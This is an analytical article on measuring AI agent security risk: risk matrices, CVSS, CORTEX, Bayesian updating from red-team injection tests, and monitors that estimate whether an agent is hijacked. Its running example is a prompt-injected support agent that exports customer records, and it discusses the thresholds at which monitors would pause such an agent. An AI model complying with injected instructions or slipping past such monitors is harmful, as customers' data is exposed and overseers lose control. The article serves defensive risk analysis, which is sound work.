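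In a passage that Wolters Kluwer quotes, Cox accepts that matrices can be very useful when probability and consequence are positively correlated. Most threats then rate high on both axes or low on both, so almost any method will put them in the right order.

### The risk priority number and CVSS

Engineers have long multiplied three ratings to score risks in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method that lists the ways a product could fail and ranks them. They rate severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10, then multiply the ratings to get a risk priority number from 1 to 1,000. A higher detection rating means the failure is harder to detect. The 1,000 combinations of ratings produce only 120 different numbers. A failure rated 10 for severity, the maximum, and 2 for each of the other factors scores 40. A minor failure rated 3 for severity and 4 for each of the other factors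 scores 48, so it gets attention first.

Krisper objects to the detection factor in particular, asking whether a hazard is any less severe because we can detect it. That depends on when we detect it. If a check on outgoing email stops 90% of exports before they leave, the expected loss falls by 90%, and the share that gets through belongs in the product as a probability. If the company only learns of an export the next morning, the records have already gone, so detection doesn't prevent the loss. The same question applies to the observability rating in NVIDIA's formula.

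Two car-industry bodies, AIAG and VDA, have moved away from multiplying ratings. According to Sensemore's *FMEA RPN calculator*, their handbook uses a table that assigns a priority to each combination of the three ratings, so that low ratings on the other two can't cancel out a high severity. The priorities are still judgements, but engineers can inspect and debate each one.

The arithmetic of CVSS has drawn similar criticism. CVSS-SIG, the group that maintains the standard, recorded "multiplicative equations issues" in its first formula and scores that bunched around a few values. In version 3, an analyst rates a flaw on eight features, and dotat.at, a technical blog, counts 2,592 possible combinations of ratings for only 101 possible scores. Any short scale merges some cases, which matters mainly when those cases differ in severity.

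In *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, Mell, Spring and colleagues compared the CVSS version 3 formula with the opinions of the experts who maintain CVSS. They did so because critics had found parts of the formula counterintuitive and the specification didn't justify them. Even perfect agreement would show only that the formula captures the experts' opinions, which could be wrong about the damage a flaw does. NIST (2022), the American standards institute that published the study, asked readers of the draft to suggest data that could provide ground truth.

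*CVSS: Ubiquitous and Broken* makes the harsher claim that the scores have no correlation with the flaws that attackers exploit. This is a strong objection to fixing flaws in order of their CVSS score, but a weaker one to the formula, because a flaw can be severe even if nobody exploits it. OWASP's score for agents uses a threat multiplier to address the missing likelihood of exploitation, but it still relies on the disputed arithmetic.

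### Multiplying averages

Real quantities can also give a wrong answer if an analyst averages each of them before multiplying. Suppose an agent faces two equally likely situations. In one, the probability of harm is 0.01 and the loss is $10,000. In the other, the probability is 0.09 and the loss is $190,000. The average probability is 0.05 and the average loss is $100,000, so their product is $5,000. But the expected loss is

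½ × (0.01 × $10,000) + ½ × (0.09 × $190,000) = $8,600.

The missing $3,600 is the covariance of probability and loss, which measures how far they rise and fall together. To calculate it, take each quantity's distance from its average, multiply the two distances, and average the result over the situations. Here the distances are 0.04 and $90,000 in both situations, either both above average or both below, so the covariance is 0.04 × $90,000 = $3,600. In general,

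average of (*p* × *L*) = average *p* × average *L* + covariance.

The covariance is negative when the larger loss comes with the smaller probability, as in the example, where the agent complied more often with requests for small exports. The product of the averages is right only when the covariance is zero.

In security, attackers tend to make the covariance positive because, unlike storms, they choose their targets. An attacker who can choose between two agents will compare what each could yield with the effort it would take. The agent with access to more valuable records is likely to attract more attempts, and more careful ones.

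Suppose a company runs the example agent in two branches. Together they receive 73 injected emails a year, and each agent complies with 2% of them. An export costs $100,000 at one branch and $700,000 at the other, so the average is still $400,000. If attackers divide the emails equally, the company's expected loss is $584,000 a year. If they send nine in ten to the $700,000 branch, the expected loss is $934,400, 60% higher. An analyst who multiplies the averages gets $584,000 in both cases.

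Defenders have the opposite effect by protecting their most valuable systems best, which lowers the probability of harm where the loss would be largest. Which effect is stronger will vary between companies, but an analyst can avoid guessing by scoring each branch separately and adding the expected losses, which gives the right total whatever the correlation. A single rating for "prompt injection" across all of a company's agents hides the differences between them that attackers look for.

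### Do ratings help people decide?

Practitioners mostly defend ratings as an aid to discussion. Julian Talbot (2018) lists Cox's criticisms and accepts that matrices have many limitations, but finds them very effective for getting timely results from a risk workshop. People who can't put a probability on a threat can often explain why they think it's likely, and a colleague can challenge the reason. A simulation with dozens of inputs is harder to challenge in a meeting.

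Cox noted in 2008 that little research had rigorously tested whether risk matrices lead to better decisions, and by 2021 there were still few experiments even on how well people understand them. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments with members of the British public. Participants saw hypothetical flood risks and answered 18 questions that involved comparing them, such as which of two risks a local government had made less likely by a larger amount.

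The first experiment had 1,426 participants, who saw either one of three matrices or a short paragraph of text. Those with a standard matrix got 7.60 questions right on average and those with the text got 7.21, a difference that could be due to chance. Those with a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the high-risk corner averaged 7.75, a statistically significant improvement over the text.

The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, also varied the labels on the scales, where each step stood for a fivefold increase. Some participants saw the steps labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups about the fivefold steps, but the second group got 10.39 questions right on average, against 7.61 for the first. The advantage remained when the researchers removed the questions that people could answer by reading the 1-to-625 labels directly.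 The labels made much more difference than the choice between a matrix and text.

Multiplying also works for labels that grow fivefold, provided each step represents a real fivefold increase, because the scores then give the right ratio between two risks. Logarithmic ratings are valid if analysts add them, but people find logarithms hard to read. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey in which 56% of professional ecologists correctly interpreted graphs with logarithmic axes, compared with 93% for ordinary axes.

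The experiments measured how well people understood risks that someone else had already rated. They didn't test whether a security team chooses better fixes with ratings than with dollar estimates or no score at all. Winton Centre's *Which risk should I fix?* recommends a matrix that combines the fivefold labels with the growing cells, a shape the British government used in its 2020 National Risk Register. Even with that design, people got only about 11 of the 18 questions right.

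## What does simulation add to a composite risk score?

A single score doesn't show how sure the analyst was of the ratings behind it. Monte Carlo simulation is meant to show this by drawing the inputs from ranges that the analyst sets, which gives a distribution of scores with a median, a spread and percentiles. How useful that distribution is depends on where the ranges came from. CORTEX, a risk score for AI systems in general that Muhammad and colleagues posted as a preprint in August 2025, is a good test case.

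### How CORTEX calculates a score

CORTEX starts from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. Muhammad and colleagues sorted incidents by hand into 29 groups of vulnerabilities, such as prompt injection and leaks of personal data. A group's likelihood, *L*, runs from 0 to 5 and depends on how its incident count ranks among the groups. Its impact, *I*, runs from 1 to 5 and reflects how severe the harm is, who is exposed and which laws it might break. Prompt injection, with 42 incidents, gets *L* = 5 and *I* = 4.

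The product of the two is 20 out of a possible 25, or 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. CORTEX transforms this scaled product with

*U* = 1 − e^(−*k* × *L* × *I*),

where *k* sets how steeply the curve rises. The published examples use *k* = 3, so *U* = 1 − e^(−2.4) = 0.909. The score is a weighted sum of *U* and five modifiers, which describe the system and its setting. For a general-purpose assistant open to the public, prompt injection scores as follows:

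| Input | What it describes | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *U* | Likelihood and impact | 0.909 | 0.35 | 0.318 |
| Context | How sensitive the use and its users are | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.105 |
| Governance | How much oversight the system requires | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.1125 |
| Technical surface | How exposed the technology is | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.060 |
| Environment | How widely the system is accessible | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.070 |
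| Residual risk | What the safeguards leave open | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 |

The modifiers contribute 0.4375 and the total is 0.756, which CORTEX calls "high". Its bands are minimal (below 0.30), low (from 0.30), moderate (from 0.50), high (from 0.70) and critical (from 0.85).

The last layer replaces fixed inputs with random draws, taking likelihood and impact from within 10% of their values and each modifier from a bell curve around its value. In 1,000 draws, prompt injection had a median score of 0.7548, a 90th percentile of 0.7706 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.0120.

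The example agent fits the profile of a public-facing assistant. CORTEX gives leaks of personal data an impact of 5, so an injection that exports customer records has the maximum *L* × *I* of 25 and scores 0.770, which is high.

### What happens at the extremes

The exponential curve that Muhammad and colleagues use is concave, so it flattens as *L* × *I* grows. Increasing *L* × *I* from 5 to 10 adds 0.25 to *U*, but increasing it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.04. They chose the exponential to make severe threats stand out, and they describe the worst combinations as escalating disproportionately, but the curve does the opposite. They recommend a larger *k* to amplify high-risk scenarios more aggressively, but this flattens the top even more. With *k* = 5, the step from 20 to 25 adds only 0.01.

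The confusion may come from economics, where a concave utility function of wealth represents risk aversion because each extra dollar is worth less than the last. When the same curve applies to harm, each extra unit of harm counts for less, so a gamble on disaster looks better than a certain moderate harm. A certain harm of 0.5 gives *U* = 0.777, while an even chance of 0 or 1 averages 0.475. A risk-averse organisation would consider the gamble worse.

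The transformation also does not change the ranking. *U* always rises with *L* × *I*, and all 29 groups in the published scorecard have the same modifiers, so the scorecard ranks them in the same order as the plain product. Six groups tie at 20 before the transformation and at 0.756 after it.

Adding the modifiers creates a different problem. In the expected-loss formula, a probability of zero makes the loss zero, but in CORTEX a threat with zero likelihood still scores 0.4375 from the modifiers. Two groups have *L* = 0 and both score 0.438, even though one has an impact of 2 and the other an impact of 4. *U* can't exceed 1, so the highest possible score for a threat to this assistant is 0.35 + 0.4375 = 0.7875. Because every score falls between 0.4375 and 0.7875, no threat to this assistant can be rated minimal or critical.

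Other systems can reach the critical tier. The default modifiers for a medical diagnostic assistant add 0.5625 to the score, so prompt injection would score 0.881. But a threat with zero likelihood would still score 0.5625 and count as moderate, because much of the score depends only on the type of system.

Under the governance modifier, better management can even raise a company's risk score. A company whose AI processes meet the ISO/IEC 42001 standard at a documented, repeatable level gets a value between 0.75 and 0.90. If outside auditors also validate those processes, the value rises to between 0.85 and 1.00, and the risk score rises with it. This makes some sense if the modifier measures how much is at stake, since regulators demand more oversight of dangerous systems, but it doesn't work as a measure of what the oversight achieves.

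A filter that cuts the example agent's expected loss by 99% does not change *L*, which comes from other organisations' incidents. An analyst could lower residual risk from 0.60 to 0.40, the bottom of its default range, but the score would only fall from 0.770 to 0.740, and the agent would remain in the high tier.

### Incident counts as a measure of likelihood

An incident count doesn't record how many uses of a system produced the incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a raw count depends on how readily people report harm, how widely they use the system, and how often each use causes harm. Only the last resembles the probability in an expected-loss calculation. The owner of the example agent can't tell from the 42 prompt injection incidents whether one email in ten carries an injection or one in 10,000.

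Reporting is also uneven. The database depends on media coverage, which, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), overrepresents large, English-speaking companies. Only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media reach the database, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). The bias can also change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) predicts that public interest in AI will increase reports, while familiarity will reduce them as individual failures stop being news. An attack that quietly copies customer records is less likely to make the news than a chatbot that insults someone, so it would get a lower *L* even if both were equally common.

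One entry in the database can represent one harm or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, self-harm by a US user who had sought support. They found two entries for 2024, covering two cases, and 12 for 2025, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Of those 12, three were safety tests and three were composite accounts, including one based on OpenAI's statement about its users.

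Muhammad and colleagues acknowledge under-reporting and geographic bias, and argue that drawing on two further sources, including the OECD's incident monitor, reduces the bias. But the OECD's monitor also collects news reports, so it has the same weakness.

Sorting the incidents introduces more judgement. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) warns that manual classification depends on the biases and abilities of whoever does it. The CORTEX paper reports sorting more than 1,200 incidents, but the counts in its table add up to 624. Its rule gives *L* = 5 to the top quarter of groups by frequency, which would be seven groups, but only three have that score. Of three groups with 12 incidents each, two have *L* = 1 and the other has *L* = 2.

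### Where the spread comes from

The standard deviation of 0.0120 for prompt injection comes almost entirely from the ranges that Muhammad and colleagues chose, rather than from the threat itself. When inputs vary independently, each one adds (weight × standard deviation)² to the variance of a weighted sum. Residual risk has a weight of 0.15 and a chosen standard deviation of 0.04, so it adds 0.006². The five modifiers together give a standard deviation of 0.010, whatever the threat. Varying likelihood and impact by 10% raises this to between 0.011 and 0.012.

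Ranges twice as wide would have given roughly twice the spread, and the paper gives no data to justify one width over another. Running more draws wouldn't resolve this, because it only reduces the noise of the simulation itself. The spread also depends on the assumption that the modifiers are independent. If they all rose and fell together, their combined standard deviation would be 0.0215 instead of 0.010.

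A range of 10% is also narrower than an ordinary disagreement between raters, because raters who disagree differ by at least one point. If a rater gave prompt injection an impact of 3 instead of 4, its score would fall to 0.730, about two standard deviations below the published median.

A percentage range works even worse for rare threats, because 10% of zero is zero. The two groups with *L* = 0 have only two and three incidents, the fewest in the table, yet the simulation keeps their likelihood fixed at zero, as if it were known exactly. Chance affects small counts proportionally much more than large ones. As a rule of thumb, a count of *n* has a relative spread of 1/√*n*, which is 15% for 42 incidents and 58% for three.

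The paper also draws conclusions from the simulation that its formula contradicts. Training data poisoning, leaks of personal data and deepfakes all have *L* = 4, *I* = 5 and the same modifiers, so their simulated medians (0.7559, 0.7551 and 0.7543) differ only because of random sampling. Yet the paper classes poisoning as bound to governance, leaks as reactive to context and exposure, and deepfakes as sensitive to exposure and residual risk. Since the weights are the same for every threat, a given change in one modifier moves all three scores by the same amount. In another case, the paper reports that lowering residual risk from 0.60 to 0.55 raised the score by 0.02 to 0.03, but under the formula it lowers the score by 0.0075.

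The simulation does have a narrow use, which is to test whether small disagreements about the inputs would change a threat's tier. For nine of the ten threats that Muhammad and colleagues simulated, they almost never would. The tenth, attackers' use of AI against the system's infrastructure, has a median of 0.511, and about a fifth of its draws would fall below 0.50, into the low tier. Someone who saw only the single score of 0.512 wouldn't know how close the threat was to that tier.

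### Assumed uncertainty is different from evidence

Muhammad and colleagues assign a distribution to each input and draw from it. They call the step that assigns the ranges "Bayesian risk aggregation", but they never use Bayes' rule or update a distribution with data.

CORTEX propagates uncertainty, meaning that it carries the assumed uncertainty of the inputs through to the result. Updating changes the inputs. Suppose a team believes that its agent complies with between 1% and 30% of injections, then tests it with 300 injections and none succeeds. If the team reruns its simulation with the old range, it will get the same distribution as before the test, apart from sampling noise. An update would first shift the range towards zero, so the simulation would show a lower risk.

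A red-team result, which comes from testers attacking the agent, can therefore affect a CORTEX score only if someone changes a rating. The technical surface modifier is the obvious rating to change, but its guidance assigns values by the kind of testing. Red-teaming of a foundation model puts the modifier between 0.80 and 0.95, whether the testers break in every time or never. If an analyst raised the modifier from 0.60 to 0.80 after a bad result, the score would rise by 0.02, but another analyst could see the same result and leave the modifier unchanged.

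*Belief at Risk* (2026) demonstrates a real update in a related setting. A language model reads evidence and assigns probabilities to hidden states, and a Bayesian filter revises the running estimate as more evidence arrives. The framework separates uncertainty about the state from risk, which it defines as the distribution of losses from decisions made under that uncertainty. CORTEX's 90th percentile mixes the two. A score of 0.7706 isn't an amount of harm, so it can't show how much harm to expect in a bad year. The case study in *Belief at Risk* uses daily share returns, so it doesn't show how well the method would work for an agent that sends email.

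### Simulation with better inputs

Simulation is more useful when it runs on real quantities and there is evidence for the ranges. Mengesha and colleagues describe each quantity by a median and an uncertainty factor, *u*. A factor of 2 means the true value is 95% likely to lie between half the median and twice the median. They admit they have no formal way to set *u*. They decline to make an estimate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

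For the example agent, suppose email logs justify a factor of 1.5 for the 36.5 injections a year, and records of past breaches justify a factor of 2 for the $400,000 loss. Four successes in 200 test injections would justify a factor of roughly 3 for the 0.02 chance of compliance. Multiplying the three lowest values and then the three highest gives a range from $32,000 to $2.6 million a year. This is too wide, because all three estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction at once. If the errors are independent and the logarithm of each quantity follows a bell curve, the combined factor is

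*u* = e^√((ln 1.5)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 2)²) = 3.9.

The expected loss then has a median of $292,000 and a 95% range from $75,000 to $1.14 million. A simulation would give the same answer and also work for distributions that have no such formula.

The calculation also serves as a sensitivity analysis by showing which input matters most. On a log scale, the chance of compliance accounts for 65% of the variance, the loss per export for 26%, and the number of injections for 9%. The team would therefore learn more from another round of tests than from better email logs.

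That range describes uncertainty about the average year. Even with all three inputs known exactly, some years would be worse than others, and two measures from finance describe the bad ones. Value at risk at the 95% level is the smallest amount that the year's loss has at least a 95% chance of not exceeding. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 5% of years. The table applies both to the example agent, whose emails are independent, and to the second agent from the first section, which has a 2% chance each year of meeting a phrasing that always works:

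| Agent | Expected loss | Value at risk (95%) | Expected shortfall (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent emails | $292,000 | $800,000 | $1.16 million |
| Shared phrasing | $292,000 | $0 | $5.84 million |

Value at risk makes the second agent look harmless because the agent causes no losses in 98% of years. Expected shortfall shows the danger because it averages the losses in the worst years. A company that wants to know whether it could survive a bad year should look at expected shortfall or the full curve of possible losses.

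*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) shows the same conflict in a simulation of a delivery business with and without AI. The business has three stages (forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them). Perrier assumes that AI usually performs better but sometimes fails badly. The stages affect one another, so he joins their distributions with a copula, a function that sets how strongly they move together. With AI at every stage, value at risk fell from 42.84 to 30.58, but expected shortfall rose from 50.45 to 63.09.

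Perrier then modelled the same business as a Markov chain that moves between working, minor failure and major failure. This time AI raised both value at risk, from 91.44 to 166.60, and expected shortfall, from 129.83 to 210.77. It also worsened the average outcome, which had improved in the copula model. All the inputs are hypothetical, so neither model is evidence about real AI. But AI worsens value at risk in one model and improves it in the other, and a reader who saw a percentile from only one of them could not know that. This is a reason to simulate an agent's losses with more than one model of how its failures are connected.

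Perrier suggests replacing hypothetical inputs with a "lookalike" distribution borrowed from a similar process with a longer record. For a warehouse robot, this could be the picking times of older machines, with a small added chance of an extreme failure. As the new system runs, its operator refits the distribution to the actual results, using a Bayesian update or another statistical method, and tests whether its shape still fits. CORTEX has no equivalent of this refitting.

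An appendix to Perrier's paper suggests asking a language model for plausible outcomes when records are scarce, and treating them as observations. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) similarly has a model play a range of cybersecurity experts and estimate probabilities. Either method could supply a first guess, but answers from one model share its mistakes. If an operator fits a distribution to 1,000 of these answers, the range will narrow as it would after 1,000 real runs, even if the system has never run.

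## How does a Bayesian model learn an agent's risk from evidence?

A Bayesian model starts with a probability distribution for an unknown quantity and revises it as data arrive. So far, the example agent's chance of complying with an injection, *p*, has been fixed at 0.02. If *p* is instead unknown and a red team makes 50 injection attempts that all fail, the observed rate of zero would be a poor estimate of *p*, because an agent that complies with 2% of injections has a 36% chance of resisting 50 in a row.

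The usual prior for a probability is a beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*). Its density is proportional to *p*^(*a*−1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b*−1), and its mean is *a* / (*a* + *b*). If *s* out of *n* attacks succeed, the probability of that result is proportional to *p*^*s* × (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*s*). Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions, so the exponents add and the posterior is another beta distribution:

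Beta(*a* + *s*, *b* + *n* − *s*).

The team adds the successful attacks to *a* and the failed ones to *b*. Under a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), every attack success rate *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After 50 failed attacks, the distribution becomes Beta(1, 51), with a mean of 1/52, or 1.9%, and a 95th percentile of 5.7%. The agent faces 36.5 injections a year and each export costs $400,000, so the expected annual loss is $14.6 million × *p*. This is about $281,000 on average and $833,000 at the 95th percentile.

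The posterior then becomes the prior for the next round of tests. If the red team makes another 50 attempts and one succeeds, the result is Beta(2, 100). The mean barely changes, to 2.0%, but the 95th percentile falls to 4.6% because the team now has twice as much data.

Uncertainty about *p* makes very bad years more likely without changing the average loss. If the rate were known to be exactly 1.9%, the chance of five or more exports in a year, which would cost at least $2 million, would be about 0.08%. Averaged over the Beta(1, 51) posterior, the chance is about 1.1%. It is higher because a high true rate would affect every injection that year.

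This assumes that the 50 attempts are independent and resemble the attacks the agent will face. The team learns little more from 50 rewordings of one injection than from a single attempt. The counts also apply only to the agent the team tested, so they become less relevant when the agent gets a new language model or tool.

### How much the prior matters

When no attack has succeeded, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), is another standard choice for an analyst who claims to know little. It gives consistent answers whether the analyst works with the probability or the odds, and it puts more weight than the uniform prior on rates close to 0 or 1. A more pessimistic team that has seen similar agents comply with about a fifth of injections could use Beta(2, 8), which has a mean of 20%.

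| Prior | Mean rate after 0 successes in 50 | Expected annual loss | Expected annual loss after 10 successes in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 1.0% | $143,000 | $306,000 |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 1.9% | $281,000 | $320,000 |
| Pessimistic, Beta(2, 8) | 3.3% | $487,000 | $344,000 |

After 50 attempts, the highest estimate among the priors is 3.4 times the lowest. After 500 attempts with ten successes, the highest is only 12% above the lowest. With only 50 attempts, someone who wants the agent approved could halve its reported risk by switching from a uniform prior to a Jeffreys prior, without running another test. A team that reports only one estimate should at least name the prior, and adding an estimate from a second prior would show readers how much the choice matters.

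### Bayesian networks and shared causes

A Bayesian network shows how an agent's defences work together, which a single compliance rate doesn't. It has a node for each uncertain event and an arrow from each cause to its effects. Each node has a conditional probability table, which gives the event's probabilities for every combination of states of its direct causes.

Suppose the example agent's 2% is the combined result of two defences, a filter that screens incoming email and the agent's own resistance to the injections that get through. Some injections are well disguised and harder for both the filter and the agent to recognise. The network has four nodes: whether the injection is disguised, whether the filter misses it, whether the agent would comply with it, and whether an export happens. Arrows run from the disguise node to the filter and agent nodes, and from those two to the export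 node. An export happens only if both defences fail.

| Injection | Share of injections | Filter misses it | Agent complies if it reads it | Chance of this type and an export |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised | 20% | 40% | 20% | 1.6% |
| Plain | 80% | 10% | 5% | 0.4% |

Each entry in the last column is the product of the other figures in its row, and the entries total 2.0%. An analyst who tested the two defences separately would find that the filter misses 16% of injections and that the agent complies with 8%. Both figures are correct, but multiplying them gives 1.28%, and an expected loss of $187,000 a year instead of $292,000, because it ignores the defences' tendency to fail on the same emails. Within each row their failures are independent, so the rates can be multiplied there.

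Analysts can also use the network to reason from effects back to causes. If an export has happened, there is an 80% chance that the injection was disguised. This probability helps in choosing a fix, because halving the filter's miss rate for disguised injections would cut the expected loss to $175,000, while halving it for plain ones would cut it only to $263,000. The share of disguised injections is the least dependable number in the table, because attackers control it. If they disguised every injection, the expected loss would be $1.17 million.

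A simpler way to get the right total is to measure the agent's compliance only on injections that have passed the filter. Half of those are disguised, so the agent complies with 12.5% of all that pass, and 16% × 12.5% is again 2%. This method needs no node for the disguise, but it doesn't show which kind of injection to work on.

Larger networks need many probabilities, since a node with ten yes-or-no causes has 1,024 rows in its table. Each entry can have its own beta distribution, but then the tests have to be divided among the entries. In a random sample of 50 injections, only about ten would be disguised, and the most important row in the example would be estimated from those alone. Drawing the network also doesn't reveal a shared cause that nobody thought of.

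### Filling a network with expert estimates

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes how to build such networks when there is little data, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply the method. Both papers come from the research organisation SaferAI, and both concern attackers who use AI as a weapon. Neither models the security of an agent that a company deploys. Their formula is nevertheless close to the one for expected loss:

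annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The method has six steps. The analysts choose scenarios, break each one into these factors, and estimate every factor assuming AI gives attackers no real help. They then pick a measure of AI ability, ask experts how each factor would change as that ability grows, and combine the answers using Monte Carlo simulation.

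Murray and colleagues built nine models, each defined by a type of attacker, target and method. They range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, and include ransomware attacks on small and large companies and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites. Each attack is a series of steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and succeeds only if every step does. Experts estimate the chance that each step succeeds given that the previous one did. This accounts for dependence between steps in the same way as testing the agent only on injections that passed the filter.

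The model also assumes independence when an attacker has alternatives. If either of two techniques is enough, the model calculates the chance of success as P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B). When each technique works against half of all targets, this gives 75%. But if both work against the same poorly defended half, the true chance is 50%.

Each network uses two benchmarks to measure AI ability: Cybench, with 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, with 40 real software vulnerabilities. The models use three levels of ability. At the baseline, AI can't solve even the easiest task considered. The "state of the art" level is the best results as of October 2025, 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. At saturation, AI can reliably do every task.

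Estimates were hard to get. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts covered only one of the nine models, ransomware against small companies. That model alone required 50 estimates from each expert in each of two rounds, with a group discussion in between. To produce the thousands of numbers required for all nine models, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five different experts. A human expert then looked for implausible answers.

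On the ransomware model, where both sources can be compared, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates compounds these gaps. If three quantities were each 70% lower, their product would be 37 times lower. The human estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. They were also so skewed by a few extreme values that the mean lay above the middle half of the distribution.

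Agreement with the experts doesn't guarantee accuracy, because there were signs that the experts struggled too. Experts might be expected to give wider ranges when their answers are far from the group's, but the correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts, with a mean of 0.38. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, which would mean that AI had made attackers weaker.

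In seven of the nine scenarios, the models estimated a higher risk at the October 2025 level than at the baseline, and the risk at saturation was significantly higher still. No single factor explained most of the increase. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet, which seems right because the choice of estimator can change the result tenfold.

Very little in this Bayesian network is learned from attacks. The researchers chose beta distributions partly because these are easy to update, but they fitted the distributions to the experts' ranges and sampled from them, much as CORTEX samples from assumed ranges. A new benchmark score changes the result, but expert judgement determines by how much. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* suggests checking predictions against recorded losses. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and recorded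 losses stay flat, the analysts should review it.

Two of the techniques would be useful for a company's own agent. One is to draw all the factors from the same expert in each run of the simulation. An expert who expects many attacks may also expect more of them to succeed, and averaging each factor across experts before multiplying would lose that covariance.

The other technique corrects for experts' tendency to report the most likely value instead of the mean. The researchers fit quantities with a PERT distribution, whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. If an export could cost between $100,000 and $1.1 million, and most likely costs $300,000, the mean is $400,000. Using the most likely value would understate the expected loss by a quarter.

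Benchmarks of an AI model's hacking skill might help to forecast how many prompt injections will arrive, but they don't show whether a support agent will comply with one. To estimate that, the network would need attack success rates measured on the agent itself.

### Treating risk as a hidden state

A red-team posterior describes the agent in general. To judge a particular run, a model has to track something that changes and that nobody can observe directly, such as whether an attacker has taken control. The Bayesian filter in *Belief at Risk* does this. At each step, it first predicts how the hidden state may have changed, using a table of transition probabilities. It then combines that prediction with *q*, the probability that a language model gives each state after reading the new evidence:

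new belief in a state ∝ predicted belief × *q*^*η*.

The results are scaled to add up to 1. The exponent *η* runs from 0, which ignores the language model, to 1, which uses its answer in full.

Suppose the example agent is either normal or hijacked, with a 1% chance of being hijacked at each step and no recovery. At each of three consecutive steps, a language model reads the agent's log and puts the chance of hijacking at 80%. With *η* = 1, the filter's probability that the agent is hijacked rises from 4% to 17% and then 46%. With *η* = 0.5, it rises from 2% to 6% and then 13%. A monitor that pauses the agent at 40% would therefore act with *η* = 1 but not with *η* = 0.5, yet the paper's table of experimental settings omits both *η* and the transition probabilities.

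Using *q* in this way is also a problem because Bayes' rule requires the probability of the evidence given the state, whereas *q* is the probability of the state given the evidence. If *q* already reflects how rare hijackings are, the filter adjusts for that rarity a second time. And if the log contains the same suspicious email at all three steps, the filter counts it three times. A lower *η* reduces the damage from repeated evidence but doesn't identify which evidence is new.

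The paper turns these beliefs into a risk measure:

Belief-at-Risk = entropy × (1 + drift) × expected shortfall.

Entropy is 0 when the filter assigns all probability to one state and 1 when it assigns equal probability to every state. Drift measures how much the beliefs have changed since the previous step. The expected shortfall covers the worst 5% of the past 60 trading days.

This is another product score, although its inputs are calculated instead of rated. It fails when the filter is certain that the agent is normal, because entropy is then zero and so is the score, even if the agent is exporting customer records. The paper warns that a confident but wrong agent can be high risk, but its formula can't represent this.

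The test used share prices from 2021 to 2025 for five large American companies and a fund that tracks the US market. The filter estimated the probability of four market states: risk-on, neutral, risk-off and crisis. Neutral was the most likely state on 84% of days. A simple portfolio based on these probabilities returned 4.4% a year, with a worst fall of 9%. The risk measure was highest between March and June 2025, around the US tariff shock. That timing is plausible, but it doesn't show that the probabilities were calibrated. The paper defines a Brier score, which would measure this by comparing the probabilities with what happened, but reports no value for it.

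To account for a safeguard, the paper multiplies the risk by 1 − *κ*, where *κ* is the proportion of incidents that the safeguard prevents. If human approval reduces unauthorised actions from 100 a year to 20, *κ* is 0.8. Comparing counts in this way could work for frequent minor errors, but not for harms as rare as the example agent's exports.

### A monitor that also looks for the cause

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a filter that estimates where a system's risk comes from and then adjusts the system. The filter has one hidden state for the fast-changing interaction with the environment and three slower ones for the risk from datasets, hardware and models. Its only data are the system's inputs and actions. It predicts the next interaction, measures how unexpected the actual interaction is, updates its estimates of the hidden states, and chooses an intervention.

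They illustrate this with an assistant that answers clinicians' questions about medicines. The monitor assigns a probability of 96% to a cautious reply, but the assistant gives a confident one without a source. The "surprise" is the negative logarithm of the 4% probability assigned to such a reply, −ln 0.04 = 3.2, above the alert threshold of 2.5. The alert only flags the reply for closer investigation, since an unexpected action may be harmless and an expected one harmful.

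The monitor represents the hidden value of dataset risk as a bell curve with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The risk rating is the probability that the hidden value is above zero, which is 0.977 for the dataset, 0.011 for hardware and 0.036 for the model. A rating above 0.90 triggers the strictest intervention, in which the monitor disables a source of doubtful origin and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant can give a confident answer. The monitor predicts that the dataset rating will then fall to 0.02.

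Banerjee and Raju chose all of these numbers, including the bell curves that point to the dataset. The example shows how the parts fit together, but it doesn't show that a monitor could find the cause from the conversation alone. To learn how conversations relate to causes, the monitor would need a database of past behaviour with verified causes. The three slow states also leave out tools, which is a serious gap for an agent that can send email. Banerjee and Raju would allow tools as an extra component.

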